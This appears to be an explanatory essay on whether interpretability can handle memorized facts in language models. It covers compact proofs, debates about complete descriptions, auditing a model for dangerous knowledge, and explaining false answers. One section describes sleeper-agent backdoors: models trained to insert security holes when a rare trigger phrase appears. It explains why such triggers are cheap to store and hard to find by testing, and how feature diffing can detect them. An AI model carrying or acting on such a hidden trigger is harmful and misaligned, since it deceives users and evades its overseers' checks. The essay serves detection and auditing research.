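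The team discusses an obvious weakness in this comparison. A table of single tokens is small, but there are so many possible strings of several tokens that someone could call the whole model a lookup table, which would explain nothing. The team answers that the lookup only has to cover the names of known entities, which are far fewer. It also expects most of the computation that matters for safety to happen in the middle and late layers. These layers may take simple representations as given, much as a program can query a database without containing its code.

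Google DeepMind doubts that a description of how a model stores facts would have practical uses if people still couldn't interpret the intermediate results. Suppose researchers proved that each neuron provides weak evidence about an athlete's sport and that the layers add up this evidence. They would know more about neural networks, but nothing new about what Pythia treats as true or might do.

A researcher does need a description of the output from the part of the model that stores the facts, but this can be much shorter than the facts themselves. The dataset of ten million invented people has 60 million entries but only six attributes. Someone who knew how to read those six attributes from a person's vector, and which later parts of the model use them, could follow how the model handles any person. A real model has many more kinds of attribute, and researchers would have to find them all.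 If they look only for an athlete's sport, they will miss whatever else the vector contains.

Nanda and his colleagues see their failure as meaningful evidence against the goal of reverse-engineering everything in a model, and they say that failing at any one task should make researchers more pessimistic about other tasks. They remain fairly optimistic about studying crucial areas closely and leaving many smaller circuits as black boxes.

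The interpretability researcher Lawrence Chan agreed that memorization is a big reason for pessimism about full reverse engineering. He gave the example of canary strings, random sequences that people put into documents to tell later whether a model trained on them. Some models can recite these strings, and a random string has no structure for an explanation to use. Chan hopes that no "interesting" cognition depends largely on such memorization. If so, researchers could recognize the circuits that build on the facts behind a dangerous capability, even if they never learn all those facts or how the model retrieves them.

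AlphaGo, which beat the world's best Go players, is a precedent for this hope. Most of its strength comes from a search procedure that people wrote and understand, although the search relies on networks that they don't understand. Language models have no such hand-written part, so researchers would have to find the equivalent inside the weights.

Evidence on Chan's hope is mixed. The model that Merullo and colleagues edited to suppress recitation stayed good at logic puzzles, which supports the hope. It also got worse at arithmetic, but this counts against the hope only if the model had stored its sums as separate facts, and whether it had is still unsettled.

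### Combustion engines and parts lists

Bushnaq thinks the debate about complete descriptions is premature. He writes that he doesn't understand how GPT-4 can talk, just as a 17th-century scholar wouldn't understand how a Toyota Corolla can move. The scholar needs an explanation of how a combustion engine works, rather than a description of every plate and cable or a discussion of how detailed the blueprint should be. Bushnaq wants to understand language models well enough to sketch a Python program that could talk, without using training to find its parameters.

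In the debate with Segerie, he said that some parts of GPT-3 only hold data, such as the name of Tom Cruise's mother, and called such a part "just a database". People knew how to build databases in 2005, but they couldn't write a program that talked. He thinks the hard part is explaining how the model selects which fact to look up and when. Someone who explained that could leave out the facts themselves, just as a programmer can explain a web browser without printing out the hard disk.

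The description Bushnaq wants would match the network's low-level behaviour exactly and still be simpler. He compares current interpretability to watching the transistors in a laptop and asking which one belongs to the browser. A better approach would first translate the transistor activity into program code, where the browser and the operating system are separate and each is made of functions that people can study one at a time.

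He expects such a translation to exist because neural networks work on data they haven't seen. He argues that if a network has more parameters than it had training examples and still generalizes, the function it computes must have a description shorter than the data, and therefore shorter than the weights. He contrasts GPT-3 with a polynomial that has the same number of parameters, 175 billion. Fitted to the same text, the polynomial would act as a lookup table and fail on anything new.

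This argument is weak for current language models because they have far fewer parameters than training tokens. Their weights are already much shorter than their data, so their ability to generalize is not evidence for a description shorter than the weights. Bushnaq also argues that many different weight settings give the same behaviour, so a network has fewer effective parameters than it appears to. This suggests that a description shorter than the raw weights exists. But by the counting argument, even the shortest exact description must be at least as long as the unrelated facts the model reproduces, so it would still include the database.

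Segerie objected that the database might be larger than Bushnaq thinks. Strong chess players memorize how to play certain endgames, and perhaps what looks like a heuristic in a chess network is often memorization with no short description. Bushnaq accepted that some parts of the network are like this. They disagree about how much of the network remains without those parts.

One reader of Bushnaq's post was unsure whether anyone could explain how GPT-4 talks without being able to explain arbitrary parts of it accurately. They suspected that a short sketch might exist but be disappointing, while a hugely complex account might be illuminating to anyone who could understand it. Another reader would be satisfied to know the principles without being able to build a full talking machine, and would accept a hand-built program that spoke a toy language as enough.

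Several readers suggested trying this on the TinyStories models, which are very small models that write children's stories. One of these models has a single layer and 21 million parameters. Its stories are mostly grammatical but wander from one sentence to the next, and the readers couldn't agree whether it does more than memorize common short sequences of words. One reader guessed that automatically translating such a model into ordinary code would produce tens or hundreds of megabytes. The model itself takes 42 megabytes at 16 bits per parameter. If the guess is right, the translation might be no shorter than the model, and someone would still have to find the principles in it.

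The challenge to hand-write a network that memorizes three-token sequences applies Bushnaq's standard only to storage. Someone who wrote a network like the trained ones would understand how the trained networks store sequences without learning any of the sequences. Nobody has yet done the same for the rest of a language model, which Bushnaq considers the difficult part.

### Measuring the whole computation

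A reply to Bushnaq's post argues that he measures the wrong length. The car's blueprint corresponds to the list of weights, but the reply starts instead from the record of everything the network does when it runs on all of its training text. An explanation is good if it shortens that record. The 17th-century scholar could follow a frame-by-frame account of a moving Corolla once he knew that sparks ignite petrol and that burning petrol expands. He would then believe that the car could move, and would only have to fit the account into his head. For neural networks, people already know the equivalent of sparks and petrol, because the basic steps are additions and multiplications.

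The reply comes from one of the researchers whose work it cites. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) turns explanations into mathematical proofs about a network's accuracy. The proof's length measures how much the explanation compresses the computation, and the accuracy it guarantees measures how faithful the explanation is. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the approach for testing mechanistic explanations found by any other method.

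The researchers trained tiny transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each had one attention layer, no MLP layers and, by a count of its matrices, 8,320 parameters. Its weights fit in 33 kilobytes, but there are 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible inputs. Running the model on all of them proves how accurate it is. A shorter proof needs some understanding of the model, because it has to treat many inputs as one case and put a bound on how much the model's behaviour can vary within that case.

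The networks pay more attention to larger numbers and copy the number they attend to. The researchers wrote 102 proof strategies that use this account to different degrees and applied them to 151 trained models. These are some of the results, averaged over the models:

| What the proof relies on | Accuracy it guarantees | Operations needed to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so it runs every input | 99.9% | about 140 trillion |
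| The model's three separate paths, and the fact that the order of the numbers hardly matters | 95.3% | about 34 million |
| A simpler account that considers fewer combinations of numbers | 70.2% | about 2 million |
| The same, with simple approximations for two of the paths | 61.0% | about 2 million |

The first shortcut cuts the work by a factor of about 4 million and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than 5 points. Jason Gross, the lead author, says in the interview *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (Filan, 2025) that this step needs only one insight, that the model gets the right answer by attending to a single number. The shorter proofs use more of the explanation but guarantee much lower accuracy, because small effects that the explanation leaves out add up.

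Gross told Filan that he expects short proofs to exist only because networks don't treat every input as a special case. A network that recalls unrelated facts has to treat every subject as a special case, so a proof that it recalls them needs a separate case for each subject. But the record of the computation is so long that a proof could include every fact and still be much shorter than the record.

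The model with about 260 million parameters holds 60 million entries about ten million invented people. Running it on every entry would take at least 3 × 10¹⁶ operations, at two operations per parameter for each entry. No entry follows from the others, so any proof has to check each one. If understanding the storage scheme cut the check to a thousand operations per entry, the proof would take 60 billion operations, about 500,000 times fewer. The understanding would be in the method of checking, which would use the facts as data.

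Gross's measure also quantifies what is lost by leaving facts out. A proof that skips a tenth of the entries can guarantee no more than 90% recall. Someone who doesn't care which people the model knows might accept that lower guarantee and save a tenth of the work.

It also changes the case against large catalogs of features. An autoencoder with enough features to cover rare concepts would be much larger than the model it describes, which seems absurd if the goal is a short description of the weights. Gross points out that such a catalog can still shorten the record of the computation, since only a few features are active on any one input. Bushnaq has worked on a related idea with Sharkey and others. Their paper, discussed in *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition* (Filan, 2025), proposes minimizing what it calls mechanistic description length. The method splits a network's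 weights into components so that each input uses as few of them as possible.

Nobody has proved anything comparable for a large language model. Running the model on every possible input takes about a minute when each input is four numbers, but with twenty numbers it would take roughly as much computation as training GPT-4. Gross's team has also started to build proofs from autoencoders on small language models. Gross expected the guarantees to be worthless unless the autoencoder had almost as many features as there were pieces of text.

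The main obstacle is noise, which may be especially bad for stored facts. In the number-picking models, a large part of the attention calculation looks random and does nothing useful. The models do slightly better without some of it. A proof still has to show that this part never does harm. The easy way is to assume the worst case at every step, but the resulting guarantee quickly becomes useless.

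Facts in superposition produce noise of this kind through cross-talk. Random keys in a high-dimensional space are almost always nearly at right angles, but a proof can't rely on "almost always". Gross says nobody knows a faster way to confirm it for randomly chosen vectors than comparing every pair. For a million keys, that is 500 billion comparisons. He suggests replacing random arrangements with systematic ones whose overlaps are easy to bound, or accepting proofs that check a random sample and so hold only with high probability. Some of the projects he advises try to remove the useless noise through training.

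### The recipe instead of the network

Lillicrap and Kording (2019) argue in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that the weights may be the wrong thing to explain. They point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that can learn to recognize objects. People who use this code understand it, and students learn it in courses. After training, the network has millions of weights, and its makers can inspect every one but can't say how the network tells a cat from a dog.

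Lillicrap and Kording attribute the difference in length between the code and the weights to where their information comes from. The code is short because people wrote it, but the weights take most of their information from the world, which is full of facts that no principle implies. For example, adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that they are red in a famous song. People know about roughly 30,000 categories of object, and Lillicrap and Kording think a person may know up to megabytes about each.

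The two researchers illustrate the range with games. Three rules are enough for unbeatable play at noughts and crosses, although there are 255,168 possible games. Nobody has found a short set of rules for strong play at Go, and any small set leaves out many others that still matter. A compressed account of a Go network would therefore describe a worse player. They conclude that people should explain a network by its architecture, its objective and the rule that adjusts its weights, and that people can point to the data but not summarize it.

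They also reject the common reply that physicists describe a gas by its temperature and pressure without tracking every atom. The atoms of a gas are interchangeable, and their past states soon stop mattering, whereas a brain cell may be unlike any other, and its connections may reflect everything that has happened to the animal since birth. The argument applies well to stored facts, since the weights that store one person's birthday can't replace those that store another's. It applies less well to grammar or arithmetic, where one method works for countless inputs.

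Lillicrap and Kording say that a good description of trained networks would let people write a powerful network directly, without a learning procedure, and they don't rule out that someone will find such a description. Bushnaq wants one too and expects to get it. But Lillicrap and Kording think knowledge of the world is most of what makes a network work, while Bushnaq thinks a program without that knowledge would still have the essential part.

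Someone who knows what text a model learned from and how training works can change the model by adding a subject or leaving one out, as the designers of limited-memory models did. This knowledge is much less useful for predicting what one particular network will do. Gross and colleagues note that networks with similar training and performance can end up with very different weights, and give this as a reason why knowing the training procedure alone is a poor basis for proofs.

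The complete recipe for training a model is far longer than the model itself if it includes the data, since the training text can take up hundreds of times as much space as the weights. A reader with the code and all the text could find out what the model would output about a minor novelist only by training it again, or by searching the text and guessing whether the model had stored the answer.

### Dangerous technical knowledge

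Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model can tell someone how to make a particular poison. An account of how the model stores and retrieves facts wouldn't answer this, because it would be the same whether or not the model had memorized facts about that poison. Bushnaq's talking program wouldn't answer it either, even if it explained language perfectly.

The auditor doesn't need all 40 billion facts, however. Chemists could list, say, 10,000 dangerous ones, and the auditor could ask the model about each in ten different ways. Those 100,000 questions would take little compute. As with the reader who already owns an encyclopedia, most of the information is in the list the auditor brings. The method misses any danger the chemists didn't think of, which is the best argument for listing every fact.

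An auditor who asks a model for a fact and gets a wrong answer or a refusal can't conclude that the model lacks it. Calderon and colleagues found that models often fail to retrieve facts they have encoded, and someone else might get the fact out with a better prompt. The auditor could look for the fact in the model's internal state, but would need to know how the model represents such facts. Auditing the training text would show only which facts the model might have memorized.

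A list of facts can also miss the danger entirely. Each step of a dangerous procedure may be harmless and widely known, and a capable model could put the steps together even if no document in its training text ever did. An auditor who read every stored fact would find nothing wrong with any of them. The danger would lie in the model's ability to combine facts, so Chan's hope of recognizing the circuits that do so becomes more relevant than the stored facts. If the model merely recites the procedure, there may be no interesting circuit to recognize.

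### A rare trigger phrase

Researchers have trained models, known as sleeper agents, to behave normally until a particular cue appears in their input. The models then do something harmful, such as inserting security holes into the code they write. Such a cue is an arbitrary stored item, much like a canary string.

A model needs very little space to store a phrase that triggers misbehavior. A phrase of five tokens from a vocabulary of 40,000 contains about 76 bits, which 38 parameters could hold at 2 bits each. Testing is very unlikely to find the phrase, because there are about 10²³ possible phrases, and trying them all at a billion per second would take more than 3 million years. Average accuracy would not reveal the problem either, because a model that misbehaves on only one phrase can still score almost perfectly.

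An auditor who wants to name the trigger phrase needs the model's memorized content, but one who only wants to stop the harm may not. If researchers know which internal state leads a model to write insecure code on purpose, they can watch for that state without knowing which phrase causes it. This is the most favourable case for leaving memorized facts out of an explanation. Lasy and colleagues' results on recitation are mildly encouraging, since a small circuit accounted for most of the switch into reciting a passage. The approach only works if researchers recognize the harmful state, and a trigger could lead to one they have never seen.

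Comparing the model with an earlier copy makes the search easier. In work that Gross described to Filan, Anthropic trained an autoencoder on a small language model, turned the model into a sleeper agent, and continued training the autoencoder to see which features changed. The features that changed most were largely related to the planted behaviour, and some responded to the trigger itself. This method helps someone who suspects that a model was tampered with after a known date, but not if the trigger was in the original training text, because then there is no clean copy.

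Showing that a model has no trigger at all is much harder. It requires either checking everything the model stores or proving that nothing it stores can lead to the harmful behaviour. Filan asked Gross whether proofs about average accuracy were any use against rare disasters. Gross replied that a proof already divides the inputs into cases and assumes the worst within each, so it is easy to give a rare case more weight or to ask for a guarantee that no input fails. The method stays the same, but the guarantee may become much weaker, and for a language model there would currently be no guarantee at all.

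### False answers about unknown people

When a model invents a birthday for someone it has never read about, the answer does not come from a stored fact. Under Google DeepMind's definition of pure memorization, nothing the model has learned helps it guess that birthday any better than knowing which answers are common. A complete list of the model's facts would help explain the false answer only because the person is missing from it.

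The explanation has to come from the mechanism that determines whether the model answers. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced part of it in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They found features that lead the model to decline by default, and other features that suppress these when a name is familiar. The model can go wrong when a name is familiar but it hasn't memorized the relevant fact. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named a famous one that he didn't write. This account is short, and it covers people the researchers never tested.

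To predict individual errors, a reader would need a list of which entries the model has stored. The list takes at most one bit per entry, which is less than the facts themselves take. Knowing which names are familiar to the model wouldn't be enough, because it may have stored a person's employer but not their birthday.

A developer can reduce a model's false answers without a list of the facts it has stored, because training can teach the model to decline when it is unsure. This probably happened between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4.
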